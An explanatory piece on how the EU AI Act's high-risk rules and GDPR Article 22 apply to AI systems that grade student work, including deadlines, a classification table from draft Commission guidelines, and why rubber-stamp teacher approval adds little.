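The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI according to the risk it poses, classifies systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Schools may still use them, but the systems must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

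A grader already in use before December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which could affect many state schools and universities. A private school that leaves its grader unchanged to avoid the rules might keep an old model that is easier to manipulate.

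The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which educational systems count. The Commission published them in May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes. The draft distinguishes grading that counts towards a final result from feedback that only helps students learn:

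| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests that count towards a final evaluation | Yes |
| Writes progress reports that teachers use when deciding grades | Yes |
| Gives pronunciation feedback that does not affect grades | No |
| Calculates a weighted average of existing grades | No |
| Flags unusual patterns in grades that teachers have already given | No |

A school cannot avoid the classification by having a teacher approve each mark, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Dividing the grader into parts does not avoid it either. A script that only adds up marks would be exempt by itself, but the European Commission treats connected components as one system if their combined output influences the decision. A model judge, its guard model and the script that adds up the verdicts would therefore probably count as one system.

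The AI Act has a separate high-risk category for systems that monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests. The draft leaves out plagiarism checks on homework, so a stand-alone scanner that looks for hidden text in essays would probably fall outside this category too. The rules could still cover the scanner if its output helped to set the grade.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

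Failing a final exam is more likely to count as a significant effect than failing a weekly quiz. If a teacher reads the work and can change the mark, the decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, although the grader would still be high-risk under the AI Act. A teacher who approves 1,000 marks without reading any of the work adds no real judgement, so the school would have a weak argument that a person made the decision.
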